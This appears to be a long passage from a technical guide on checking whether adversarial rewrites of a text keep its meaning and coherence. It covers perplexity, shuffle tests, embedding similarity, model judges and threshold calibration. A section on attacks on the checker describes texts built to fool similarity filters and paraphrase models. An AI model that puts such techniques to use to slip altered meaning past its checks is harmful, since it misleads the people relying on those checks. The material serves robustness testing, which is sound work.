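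This rewrite is mostly good. It merges sentences, keeps both rules and makes the exception clear. Checking it against the list reveals one problem. The crew should stop when the new valve arrives, not when the leak stops, which might be sooner or later. Checking the rewrite against the original also reveals an addition, because nothing in the original identifies Brandt as an engineer. A check only for missing facts would overlook this, as in the medical retellings.

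The tester can easily repair both problems by deleting "the engineer" and ending the passage with "until the new valve arrives". After each repair, the sentences that depend on the change are worth rereading. If a repair would need several further changes, restoring the original wording is usually simpler.

*R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021) describes an adversarial search that alternates between rewriting a text and rolling back edits. Once the target model makes a mistake, the method undoes each edit that the mistake doesn't depend on. This keeps the final text closer to the original and leaves a person fewer changes to check. The method can also keep edits that have no immediate effect on the model, so it can find combinations that a greedy search would miss.

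Xu and colleagues tested this only on short texts, with average lengths between 8 and 43 words. In a passage, undoing one edit at a time can cause an error. If a rewriter has changed "bypass valve" to "diverter valve" everywhere and the search restores the old name in one sentence, the station seems to have two valves again. The tester should therefore group edits that depend on each other and keep or undo each group as a whole. After rolling back edits, the tester also has to check the final text against the list again, because it differs from the version that passed the first check.

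## Checking that the rewritten text is still coherent

A rewrite can keep every fact on the tester's list and still be hard to follow. If the Denby passage opened with the night crew's instructions, then gave the ban on leaks, and mentioned the leak itself only at the end, each statement would be true, but a reader would have to work out how they were related. A rewrite can also read smoothly but be wrong. For example, "Brandt measured a leak of 12 litres an hour, well above the general limit of 20" contradicts both the original and itself.

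Both faults spoil a test because a careful person might also fail on a muddled text. A model's failure on such a text is therefore poor evidence that the model depends on irrelevant wording.

### Why perplexity is a poor substitute

Perplexity takes little compute, so testers often use it to screen rewrites. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured which changes to a text affect it. They damaged 500 passages of 100 to 400 words in nine ways. A language model did some of the damage by rewriting up to three sentences per passage, for example to contradict another sentence, and a program did the rest by shuffling or replacing text. As a control, the language model paraphrased up to three sentences without changing their claims.

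The table shows how far each change moved the average log-perplexity from that of human-written text, measured in units of the normal variation between human samples.

| Change to the passages | Shift in perplexity |
|---|---:|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 |
| Disconnected transition | 0.5 |
| Reversed cause | 0.8 |
| Contradiction | 1.1 |
| Shuffled sentences | 7.4 |
| Shuffled words | 46.9 |

A contradiction moved perplexity slightly less than a harmless paraphrase did, so no threshold could have accepted the paraphrases and rejected the contradictions.

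GPT-2, a model from 2019, computed the perplexity, and a stronger model would probably detect more faults. But any model's perplexity is an average over the whole text, which hides local faults. In a passage of twenty equally long sentences, doubling the perplexity of one sentence raises the passage's perplexity by a factor of 2^(1/20), or about 3.5%. Kaneko's filter allowed an increase of 20%, so a single sentence would need about 38 times its normal perplexity to exceed the limit.

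Perplexity is more informative when measured at the exact point of the fault. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of short stories. Both stories in a pair contain the same target sentence, such as one in which Mary orders a cheeseburger, but it conflicts with the earlier text in only one of them. Depending on the model, the perplexity of the target sentence identified the incoherent story 69% to 88% of the time. However, a tester usually doesn't know in advance which sentence to measure, as the researchers did.

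There is also a theoretical reason to be cautious about perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a class of transformer language models, if a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model predicts wrongly. The proof is about choosing between models, not screening rewrites, but it shows that low perplexity does not guarantee correctness.

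### The shuffle test

Researchers have mostly evaluated measures of coherence with the shuffle test, in which a model must distinguish a text from a copy with its sentences in random order. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on this task using newspaper articles. The model reached 97.8% accuracy after less than ten minutes of training.

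Laban and colleagues doubted that a model trained on shuffled texts learns much about coherence, because it can learn telltale signs of shuffling, such as an opening sentence that begins with "He". They proposed testing only models that had never trained on shuffled text. GPT-2, for instance, can be tested by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to the original text than to the shuffled version. The medium-sized GPT-2 averaged 92.9% accuracy across news, legislation and Reddit posts.

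They also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of consecutive sentences. In a text of twenty sentences, shuffling single sentences can break all 19 links between neighbours, but shuffling four blocks of five can break at most three. If we swap the two halves of the Denby passage, the order becomes 4-5-6-1-2-3. The only new link is from sentence 6 to sentence 1, although sentence 4 now opens the passage with "However" and has nothing before it to contrast with.

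| Sentences per block | People, news | GPT-2, news | GPT-2, legislation | GPT-2, Reddit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 85.3% | 94.5% | 53.8% |

People stayed accurate but needed about 40% more time for the larger blocks. On Reddit posts, GPT-2 fell almost to chance (50%).

High accuracy on the original shuffle test therefore shows that a model can recognise severe disorder, but not that it can recognise one pronoun with the wrong referent in a text whose sentences are in a sensible order, which is a more typical fault in an adversarial rewrite. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that shuffling sentences changed perplexity about seven times as much as planting contradictions did. CoRPG's COH score may also be less sensitive to faults other than disorder, because it uses ALBERT, which learned to judge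 sentence order. The shuffle test is also easier than a tester's task, because the model only has to pick the worse of two versions, whereas a tester must decide whether a particular rewrite is good enough.

### Earlier attempts to measure finer breaks

Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, built tests for specific kinds of incoherence. They measured a model's surprise at each token, which is −log₂ p for a token with probability p, and averaged it over the part of the text that mattered. A model passed an item if the incoherent version surprised it more, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for a small GPT-2, except in the last row, which is for DialoGPT, a related model trained on conversations:

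| Incoherent version | Items passed |
|---|---:|
| All sentences shuffled | 86% (stories), 96% (dialogues) |
| Earlier sentences shuffled, surprise measured at the last | 50% (stories), 72% (dialogues) |
| Implausible ending to a story | 61% |
| Noun repeated where the original has a pronoun | 42–56% |
| Connective replaced by another | 33–100%, with one result at 28% |
| Speaker contradicts their own earlier statement | 59% |

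Some of the low scores are less serious than they look. Repeating a noun is often clumsy but rarely incoherent. The 28% comes from replacing "as" with "since" where both can mean "because", so the replacement may not have been wrong. The contradiction result is more worrying, although some of those pairs weren't clear contradictions either. In one pair, the speaker says their nursing skills help when they volunteer, then says they teach in a kindergarten.

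*BBScore*, by Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), measures the path that a text takes from its first sentence to its last. An encoder turns each sentence into a point, and the score compares the path through these points with a Brownian bridge, a random path with fixed ends. If the path runs from a to b over T steps, its position at step t has this mean and variance:

μ(t) = a + (t/T)(b − a)

σ²(t) = σₘ² · t(T − t)/T

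The variance is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, so a coherent text may stray from its subject halfway through but has to return to it by the end. The constant σₘ², estimated from texts of the same kind, sets how far it may stray. A lower score means the text is closer to the expected path.

On Wikipedia articles about cities, BBScore picked the original over the shuffled version 83.4% of the time, and 78.7% of the time when the researchers shuffled the text in blocks of ten sentences. When they shuffled only three neighbouring sentences, its accuracy fell to 50.3%. Adding a classifier trained on the task raised the first two figures to over 98%, but the third only to 55.2%. BBScore is therefore a poor fit for checking adversarial rewrites, which are more likely to contain a small local fault than a complete reshuffle. Sheng and colleagues also hadn't yet compared it with people's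 ratings.

### Model judges

A tester can instead ask a language model whether a text is coherent. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from 2026, rate their passages from 0 to 10. In the same units as before, contradictions moved the average rating by 16.2 and reversed causes by 9.5, while harmless paraphrases moved it by only 0.3. The ratings reflect faults that perplexity misses. But these are averages over hundreds of passages, and a difference that shows up in an average may be too small to tell a tester whether any one passage is faulty. CHORD, the researchers' own measure, has the same limit because it compares whole collections of texts. A tester could use it to find out that a batch of rewrites is less coherent than human writing, but not to decide which ones to discard.

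Judges have done worse on individual texts. When de Langis and colleagues asked six models to rate their stories from 1 to 7, the best model rated coherent stories only 1.66 points higher on average than incoherent ones, and for four models the gap was less than one point. The two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, sometimes reported faults that weren't there. Internal measures also showed that the models were less sensitive when a character broke a trait established in the story than when an event didn't suit its setting. That is a concern for documents like the Denby passage, where the decisive rule comes only from the text and not from general knowledge. All six models were open-weight and had at most 72 billion parameters.

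Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested stronger models on 414 short stories, half of which contained a planted contradiction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 76% correctly, the same as a group of English students. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, o1 scored highest, at 61%, and most models were close to chance. Extra reasoning usually helped little. For example, o1 scored 71% on the short stories at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest.

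These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones are probably better, and they may also contradict themselves less when they write. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used an automated checker to look for contradictions in long stories by many models. The checker found about one per 88,000 words in GPT-5's stories (0.113 per 10,000), though it may have missed some. The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to story length for the models the paper examined.

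Ahuja and colleagues also ran their best judge on untouched stories. It flagged a contradiction in 14% of one set and 31% of another. It flagged 27% to 53% of various models' modern retellings of the first set, and at least 45% of their summaries of the second. Some of the new contradictions were real. In one story, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. A summary left out the brothers, so the dragon gave chase while he was supposed to be asleep. But because the judge also flags originals, a flag on a rewrite doesn't prove that the rewriter introduced a contradiction. A tester has to run the judge on both texts and look for new contradictions.

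### Comparing the rewrite with the original

The following procedure takes the original as the standard, so the rewrite doesn't have to be more coherent than the text it came from.

1. Match the mentions. For each person or thing, list every expression that refers to it in the original and in the rewrite. Check that each pronoun and shortened phrase in the rewrite has one clear referent, and that it is the right one.
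2. Match the terms. For each concept that the original calls by a single name, check that the rewrite also uses a single name.
3. Compare the relations. Write down how each sentence or group of sentences bears on the next, for example as a reason or an exception, and do the same for the rewrite. A missing connective is fine if a reader would still infer the relation.
4. Search for contradictions between distant sentences. Collect all the claims about each subject, especially quantities, dates and rules, and compare them with one another.

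Here is a rewrite of the Denby passage with several faults:

> (1) On Monday, Helen Brandt inspected the bypass valve at the Denby pumping station. (2) She found that it was leaking 12 litres an hour. (3) The station's manual allows leaks of up to 20 litres an hour. (4) However, the bypass valve supplies the emergency pump, and the handbook allows no leak on that line. (5) Meanwhile, Brandt ordered a new one. (6) Until it arrives, the night crew must replace the 20 litres that leak out every hour.

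Every sentence is grammatical, and a perplexity filter would probably accept the passage.

| Step | Original | Rewrite | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mentions | "a new bypass valve", then "it" | "a new one", then "it" | Brandt may have ordered a new pump |
| 2. Terms | "manual" in sentences 3 and 4 | "manual", then "handbook" | There may be two sets of rules |
| 3. Relations | Sentence 5 is a result of sentence 4 ("therefore") | The two merely happen at the same time ("Meanwhile") | Brandt has no stated reason for the order |
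| 4. Contradictions | 12 litres an hour in sentences 2 and 6 | 12 litres in sentence 2, 20 in sentence 6 | The leak has two different sizes |

The change from "manual" to "handbook" is the most serious fault when the question is whether the leak complies with the manual. If the handbook is a separate document, the manual contains only the general limit, and the correct answer changes from no to yes. The other three faults don't change the answer, but they could still confuse a model, so a tester should repair them before running the test. The steps overlap somewhat, since someone who lists the mentions of the manual in step 1 will notice the handbook there too.

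A person can do all this for a short passage in a few minutes. In a long document, step 4 is the hardest for people. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, cite psychological research showing that readers often miss contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, especially when the conflicting sentences are far apart.

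One way to automate step 4 is to run an entailment model on every pair of sentences. Ahuja and colleagues tried this on their short stories and got 53% accuracy, mostly because pairs that are consistent in context can seem to conflict on their own. Sentences 3 and 4 of the Denby passage are an example, since one permits leaks and the other forbids them. Even a false alarm rate of 1% per pair would produce about seven false alarms in a document of 38 sentences, which has 703 pairs.

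Narrowing down the pairs first and judging them in context works better. Li and colleagues' checker uses a language model to extract passages that are likely to conflict, one category at a time, including timelines and factual details such as names and quantities. The model then compares the extracts in pairs and quotes the evidence for each contradiction. *LegalWiz* (2025), which planted contradictions in long legal documents, found that combining an entailment model with a language model gave the best balance between false alarms and missed faults.

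Whatever the method, the judge should quote both conflicting sentences. A bare verdict that the text is inconsistent is hard to check and doesn't show the tester what to repair. Judges may also stop at the first fault they find. To address this, Tan and colleagues delete the flagged sentences, ask the judge again, and repeat until it finds nothing more. A final call then reviews all the flagged sentences and drops any that don't seem inconsistent. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, this was the best all-round method they tried for locating inconsistent sentences. However, deleting a sentence can create new gaps, so the tester should confirm any later findings against the full text. In the original passage, for example, "therefore" has nothing to refer to without sentence 4.

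### Measuring how often the check is wrong

Before relying on the procedure, a tester should measure how often it rejects sound texts and how often it accepts broken ones.

Running step 4 on untouched originals gives the first rate for that step. This doesn't work for steps 1 to 3, because comparing a text with itself never shows a difference. Those steps need harmless paraphrases that a person has approved. Liu and colleagues' controls are a good model because they have as many edited sentences as the damaged versions. If the check rejects many of these paraphrases, it is reacting to new wording rather than incoherence.

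For the second rate, plant faults in originals and count how many the check misses. The faults should include all four kinds, some close together and some far apart. Breaking a pronoun or a term takes a small edit by hand. For contradictions between distant passages, Ahuja and colleagues used this method:

1. Choose a fact from the first part of the text that matters moderately to the rest.
2. Have a language model rewrite the whole text as if that fact were false.
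3. Join the original first part to the rewritten later parts.
4. Have people confirm that the result contradicts itself.

The last step is essential because, even after an automatic filter, people accepted only about 70% of the edited stories as containing a real contradiction. If the tester counted the rest as faulty, the check would be wrongly marked down for finding no fault in them.

A planted fault should count as found only if the judge points to the right sentences. Tan and colleagues measure this with evidence recall, the share of the faulty sentences that the judge reports, and evidence precision, the share of the reported sentences that are faulty. If the fault lies in sentences 2 and 6 and the judge reports 2, 3 and 6, recall is 100% and precision is 67%. Both measures are necessary because a judge that reported every sentence would have perfect recall.

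The tester should publish the two error rates separately, because the share of accepted rewrites that are broken also depends on how many were broken before the check. Suppose the check rejects 14% of sound texts and accepts 30% of broken ones. If 100 of 1,000 rewrites are broken, it accepts 774 sound rewrites and 30 broken ones, so about 4% of the accepted rewrites are broken. If an adversarial search has produced more broken texts, and 500 of the 1,000 are broken, the same check accepts 430 sound rewrites and 150 broken ones, so the share is about 26%.

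## Checking meaning with similarity scores and model judges

A rewrite can be coherent and still change the meaning. If a rewriter changes the Denby leak from 12 litres an hour to 15 in both sentence 2 and sentence 6, no sentence contradicts another, but the leak rate no longer matches the original. To catch such changes, testers often compare the rewrite with the original using a single score, either from an embedding model, as in TextFooler's filter, or from a model judge that rates the pair. Both kinds of score usually drop less for the same error in a longer text.

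### Why one score loses sensitivity with length

Suppose a text has n sentences, each represented by a vector of length 1, and the document's vector is their average. Let r be the mean cosine between the vectors of two different sentences. Suppose we then change one sentence so that its new vector has a cosine of c with its old one, while its cosines with the other sentences' vectors stay the same.

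Cosine ignores the length of a vector, so we can work with the sum of the sentence vectors, s, instead of their average. Its squared length adds up the cosines of every sentence with every sentence. Each of the n sentences has a cosine of 1 with itself, and the other n(n − 1) cosines average r:

|s|² = n + n(n − 1)r

The new sum, s′, has the same length. The product s·s′ differs from |s|² in a single term, where the old sentence meets its replacement and c takes the place of 1. So s·s′ = |s|² − (1 − c), and dividing by |s|² gives the similarity of the two documents:

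similarity = 1 − (1 − c) / (n + n(n − 1)r)

The table uses c = 0.8 and r = 0.3. In the last column, every sentence changes by the same amount. This multiplies the loss by n if the new vectors also have the same cosines with one another as the original vectors.

| Sentences | One sentence changed | Every sentence changed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.923 | 0.846 |
| 6 | 0.987 | 0.920 |
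| 20 | 0.9985 | 0.970 |

The changed sentence fails a threshold of 0.85 on its own, but with one unchanged sentence beside it, the text scores 0.923 and passes. Even if every sentence in a twenty-sentence text changes this much, the score is still 0.970. The changes point in different directions and partly cancel out, while what the sentences share, such as their topic, adds up. A threshold chosen for sentences will therefore accept almost any change to a document.

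Raising the threshold for longer texts doesn't solve the problem. If a rewriter faithfully paraphrases all twenty sentences, and each new sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original, the document scores 0.9925. A copy with one false sentence scores 0.9985, so any threshold that rejects the false copy also rejects the faithful paraphrase.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derive the same squared length, apart from a factor of n², and use it to prove that the average of a text's sentence vectors lies further from those vectors the more the sentences differ in meaning. Most embedding models process the whole text at once, so the averaging formula is only an approximation for them, though it seems to be a fair one. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, fitted each document's vector as a weighted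 sum of its sentences' vectors, and the fit explained about 88% of the variance on average.

But the weights weren't equal. Earlier sentences tended to count for more, even after the researchers shuffled the sentence order, so an error near the end of a document may lower the score less than the formula predicts. Deleting half the sentences from the middle of a document still left a median similarity of 95%. The same deletion would remove both leak rules from the Denby passage.

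TextFooler partly avoids this dilution by comparing only a window of 15 words around each substitution (Morris, 2020, *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*). This keeps the score sensitive to the changed word, but not to a conflict with a sentence outside the window. For example, replacing "bypass valve" with "diverter valve" in sentence 4 creates a mismatch with sentence 1, which is outside the window.

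### False copies and faithful rewrites

Measurements on real passages agree with the calculation. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) used a language model to produce two versions of each of about 83,000 passages averaging 116 words. One was a faithful rewrite in a different style, and the other was a near-copy with a single false detail, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. On the 8,327 passages reserved for testing, a small embedding model gave the false copies an average similarity of 0.992 and the faithful rewrites 0.827. It ranked the false copy higher 99.6% of the time.

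The faithful rewrites were also about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the gap. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrite added the least length, the false copy scored an average of 0.12 higher. Adeola then trained the model to rank the faithful rewrite first, and it still did so only 29% of the time.

Similarity scores can miss a change in meaning even in a single long sentence. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a sentence about research grants differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Negating one of them raises their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

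*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examines software that uses a fixed cosine threshold to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. One check in live use, with a threshold of 0.60, accepted all 15 faithful rewrites and all 56 edits that broke the meaning. The lowest score among the 56 bad edits was 0.83, and one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

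The cause is partly that reversing an instruction often means changing one word, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly all of them. A score that mostly follows wording will then rank the reversal above the paraphrase. To separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The best two of nine encoder set-ups scored the paraphrase higher in about 79% to 90% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. So some embeddings carry useful information about meaning, but a tester can't easily use it to set a pass mark, because the best threshold typically differed by 0.26 between pairs with high and low word overlap.

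Frias also tried adjusting the threshold for word overlap. The adjusted check scored 0.75 on one set of edits but only 0.53 on a second set written separately, where chance is 0.5. The first set has only 5 faithful rewrites and the second only 10, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a tester who had used only the first set would have trusted a check that barely worked on the second.

Embedding scores also reflect what a text mentions, whether or not the author agrees with it. Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026), in *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts*, compared encyclopedia entries on three theories of ethics. When they removed the passages where each entry discusses rival theories, along with names, headings and some other material, similarity fell in 23 of 24 comparisons. A rewrite that attributes a rejected view to the author would keep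 almost the same vocabulary, so an overall score may hardly change.

### Scores for unrelated texts

Length also affects the scores of texts that have nothing to do with each other. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 Reddit comments and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They then measured the average cosine between different comments:

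| Encoder | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |

A third encoder, mpnet, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore accept a typical pair of unrelated comments with DeBERTa but reject nearly all such pairs with mpnet.

This effect had distorted the results of one study. Liu had reported that conservatives' comments on one forum became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments on another changed much less. Liu and Shu later replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, preserving only length. The random comments reproduced 81% of the reported difference between the groups.

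### How model judges score one altered sentence

A model judge can compare two texts directly, without first turning each into a single vector. Aksoy and colleagues tested how such judges respond when one sentence in a document changes. Each comparison worked like this:

1. Take a sentence from the middle of a Wikipedia article and alter it in one of three ways: insert "not", replace a name, place or date with another from the same article, or swap "and" and "or".
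2. Put up to nine sentences before it and up to nine after it. These are either its original neighbours or a passage from an unrelated article.
3. Put the same sentences around the unaltered version.
4. Ask the judge to rate the two texts' semantic similarity from 0 to 100.

The seven judges were GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the open-weight Gemma 4. The 7 judges, 3 alterations, 2 kinds of surroundings and 100 combinations of sentences before and after make 4,200 settings. Each judge scored at least 100 documents in each of its settings.

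If a judge scored a text by the percentage of sentences left unchanged, a text of k sentences with one altered would score 100(k − 1)/k, which is 50 for two sentences, 83 for six and 95 for nineteen. A score above this baseline implies that the altered sentence keeps some of its meaning, and a score below it implies that the change damages more than that sentence. All seven judges gave longer texts higher scores on average. With the original surrounding text, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini scored above the baseline at every length, while GPT-4o scored below it at nearly every length.

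Every judge penalised negation most, then a changed name or date, then a swap of "and" and "or". This makes sense as a rough ranking, since negation asserts the opposite of the original. But the researchers always negated a sentence by inserting "not", so the scores may reflect the presence of that word rather than the change in meaning. The ranking can also be wrong for a particular task. In a safety manual, for example, changing "close the valve and stop the pump" to "close the valve or stop the pump" could be the most dangerous edit.

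The size of the penalties varied greatly, even between models from the same company:

| Measure (original surroundings) | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score of a single sentence against its negation | 18 | 52 |
| Gap between an "and/or" swap and a negation | 37 points | 5–6 points |
| Pairs scoring 90 or more, for texts of 15–19 sentences with one negated | 16% | 99% |

With a threshold of 90, a tester would accept nearly every long text with a negated sentence when using Sol, but reject most of them when using GPT-4o. Sol's high scores aren't necessarily mistakes, because it was prompted to rate overall similarity, and the percentage of sentences left unchanged in a text of this length would also be 93 to 95. But a tester needs to know whether the correct output has changed, and one negated sentence can change it.

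Judges also gave higher scores when the surrounding text was unrelated, by up to 9.7 points, in 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and alteration. One of the paper's examples alters a claim about whether O'Hare airport is busier than Midway. The altered claim conflicts with the sentences around it in an article about O'Hare, but hardly matters in an article about the film *Goodfellas*. Aksoy and colleagues had considered the opposite possibility, that a judge would treat one odd sentence among many related ones as a minor slip, but the results fit the idea of conflict with nearby sentences better. Someone who tests a judge by planting errors in filler text may therefore underestimate how strictly it scores real documents.

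GPT-4o and Gemma also penalised an alteration more heavily in the first half of a document than in the second. With the alteration in its original context, the difference was up to 5.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.0 for Gemma, compared with about one point or less for the other five judges. With GPT-4o or Gemma, a false claim in the conclusion could therefore pass a threshold that the same claim would fail in the introduction.

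Individual scores are also noisy. Because of the design, judges happened to score some of the same pairs of single sentences twice. Depending on the judge, the two scores matched exactly for only 19% to 70% of pairs, and differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average. When a rewrite scores close to the threshold, one call to the judge may not settle whether it passes.

The study only compared texts that differed in one sentence. In a real rewrite most sentences differ, and the judge has to notice one harmful change among many harmless ones. That is probably harder, so the results may overstate how well the judges would do on real rewrites.

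### Changing the prompt

Similarity between documents has no agreed definition, so the prompt has to include one. Aksoy and colleagues ran Gemma on the same documents with four prompts. The main one defined similarity by ideas instead of wording and described four bands of scores. Another left out the bands, and a third adapted a standard scale for sentences, with six levels from "completely dissimilar" to "completely equivalent".

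The fourth prompt didn't ask for a score. Gemma listed the facts in each document as triples of subject, relation and object, and a program compared the lists. If A and B are the two sets of triples, the score is the share of all the triples that appear in both:

score = 100 · |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

| Prompt | Mean score with a negated sentence | Identical documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Definition with four bands | 81 | 100 in over 99% of cases |
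| Definition only | 91 | 100 in over 99% of cases |
| Six-level scale | 64 | 100 in over 99% of cases |
| Triples | 47–51 (range of means for all three alterations) | 58 on average |

The main effects had the same direction under the first three prompts but differed in size. Removing the bands cut Gemma's extra penalty for early negations from 6.0 points to 0.9. The six-level scale made Gemma much stricter about negation but did little to help it catch "and/or" swaps. Gemma gave nearly half of the negated pairs exactly 66, the top score in the level for texts that differ in some important information, but it put 75% of the "and/or" swaps in the top level, which is for documents that mean the same thing.

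Comparing documents with themselves exposed a serious fault in the triples method, which looks like the most objective one. Gemma often extracted different triples from the same text on different passes. For example, one sentence says that a half-built sloop was christened *Stork* on a certain date. One pass used "the half-built sloop" as the subject of the triple containing the date, and the other used "Stork". The sentence scored 33 against itself, which is what the formula gives if each pass finds two triples and only one matches.

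Longer documents had more triples that could differ, so the average score for identical documents fell from 71 for texts of up to three sentences to 53 for those of fourteen or more. An altered pair outscored an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time, compared with about 50% if the alterations had made no difference. Without this control, a tester might have taken a score of 50 to mean that a rewrite had lost half its meaning. More forgiving matching or a lower temperature might reduce the noise, but the tester would have to run the control again to find out.

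### Attacks on the checker

An adversarial search may return a text that exposes an error in the similarity filter instead of the target model. Morris calls a text that fools the filter a second-order adversarial example. In one case, "Two men are sitting down" becomes "Two women are standing down". An entailment model correctly changes its answer, but the similarity filter doesn't detect the change in meaning, so an ordinary attack would count the new answer as an error.

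To measure this weakness, Morris ran an attack that replaced at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the filter's similarity score high. Morris then compared how many of these texts and how many ordinary synonym swaps each filter let through at different thresholds. Sentence-vector similarity scored 0.38 to 0.73 and BERTScore 0.29 to 0.59, where higher is better and 1 is the maximum. BERTScore did worse in all nine comparisons, which is a concern for attacks that use it as a filter.

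At any threshold, successful synonym attacks were more than twice as common as successful antonym attacks. Morris takes this as a sign that most adversarial examples reveal real errors in the target model. But the comparison treats every accepted synonym swap as valid. The synonyms came from WordNet, and Chiang and Lee later found that most replacements in a WordNet-based attack had the wrong sense, so the share of real errors could be lower.

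Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, built unrelated texts that models treat as equivalent. One model assigned at least 99% confidence to a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer being a paraphrase of a string beginning "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem". A perplexity filter would catch this string, so the researchers also generated more fluent texts, which fooled two paraphrase models 99% and 89% of the time. On one of the two datasets, a perplexity threshold strict enough to remove 90% of these texts would also have removed 95% of the genuine ones.

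These attacks needed full access to models that are now old, and most searches don't target their filter so directly. However, repeated attempts create a similar risk. Kaneko's search, for example, tried 256 abstracts for each paper. If 50 candidates in such a search change the meaning, and the filter has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, assuming independent errors.

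Model judges can be unreliable too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 labels verified by people to test judges that decide whether a model's reply is harmful. The judges often did little better than chance on the unusual outputs that attacks produce, and part of the reported success of many attacks came from the judges' errors.

A second checker can reduce the risk if its errors differ from the first one's. Song and colleagues found that 34% to 65% of the texts built to fool one BERT model also fooled another trained from the same starting point, but none fooled RoBERTa, which had a different starting point. A tester should therefore choose a second judge from a different model family and use it only on the final texts, because a search guided by its scores can also exploit its errors.

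### Calibrating a threshold

Since scores depend so much on the judge, the prompt and the length of the text, a tester should set a separate threshold for each combination. An embedding model has no prompt but still needs a threshold for each range of lengths. Setting one requires pairs of texts whose correct verdict is already known:

| Control pair | What the scores reveal |
|---|---|
| Two identical texts | Whether the method gives full marks when nothing has changed |
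| Two unrelated texts of the same length | How high a score can be without any shared meaning |
| An original and a faithful rewrite | How much harmless rewording lowers the score |
| An original and a near-copy with one planted change | Whether the method registers the change at all |
| An original and a full rewrite with one planted change | Whether it still registers the change amid harmless rewording |

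The last row most resembles an invalid rewrite, so it should count most. A tester can make these pairs by altering a faithful rewrite that a person has approved. The changes should suit the task, so for the Denby manual they might alter a limit, remove the exception or turn "must" into "should". The tester should make them in real documents of the right length, some near the start and some near the end, because unrelated filler and position can both shift a judge's scores.

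The controls can be based on existing tools. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests whether a judge changes its verdict when an edit reverses the correct label, and whether it keeps its verdict after changes to wording, layout or length. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), the harmless edits change only the surface of a sentence and keep its length nearly the same, so length can't explain a difference in scores. A model from another family checks the edits, and people decide whether a claim has become broader or narrower.

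A judge's perfect score is weaker evidence when few changes were planted. If a judge rejects all 20 planted changes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 rejections without a miss, because a judge that misses 5% of changes would catch 59 in a row less than 5% of the time. A tester who needs this assurance for three ranges of length needs to plant 177 changes, 59 for each.

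The threshold then has to work on texts that were not used to set it, preferably by different writers or from a different rewriting model. Frias's adjusted check failed this test. Any change to the judge's version or prompt also requires repeating the calibration, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 differed widely on the same documents.

Suppose that, for texts of 15 to 19 sentences, faithful rewrites score between 86 and 97 and rewrites with a planted change score between 82 and 95. A threshold of 96 rejects all the rewrites with planted changes, but also most of the faithful ones. That may be worthwhile, since a tester can usually generate more rewrites easily, whereas an invalid rewrite that passes can look like a failure of the target model. If almost no faithful rewrites pass, the tester can still use the score to remove obvious failures, such as a rewrite with a missing paragraph, but not to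 determine whether the rest are valid.

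## Checking meaning piece by piece

A tester can avoid the weakness of whole-document scores by comparing the texts in smaller parts, such as single claims or the answers to specific questions. The comparison also shows the tester which parts to repair.

Here is another rewrite of the Denby passage:

> On Monday, Helen Brandt inspected the bypass valve at the Denby pumping station and measured a leak of 12 litres an hour. The station's manual permits leaks of up to 20 litres an hour, but none on the line to the emergency pump. Brandt ordered a new bypass valve from the manufacturer. The night crew must add 12 litres of water to the tank every hour.

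The altered text reads well and every number is right, but it no longer mentions that the bypass valve feeds the emergency pump. Without that fact, a reader can't tell which of the two rules applies to the leak, so the correct answer to the compliance question changes from "no" to "unclear".

### Entailment in both directions

Mutual entailment between two documents is hard to judge in one go, so a tester can break it down:

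1. Split the original into claims, each short enough to be simply true or false.
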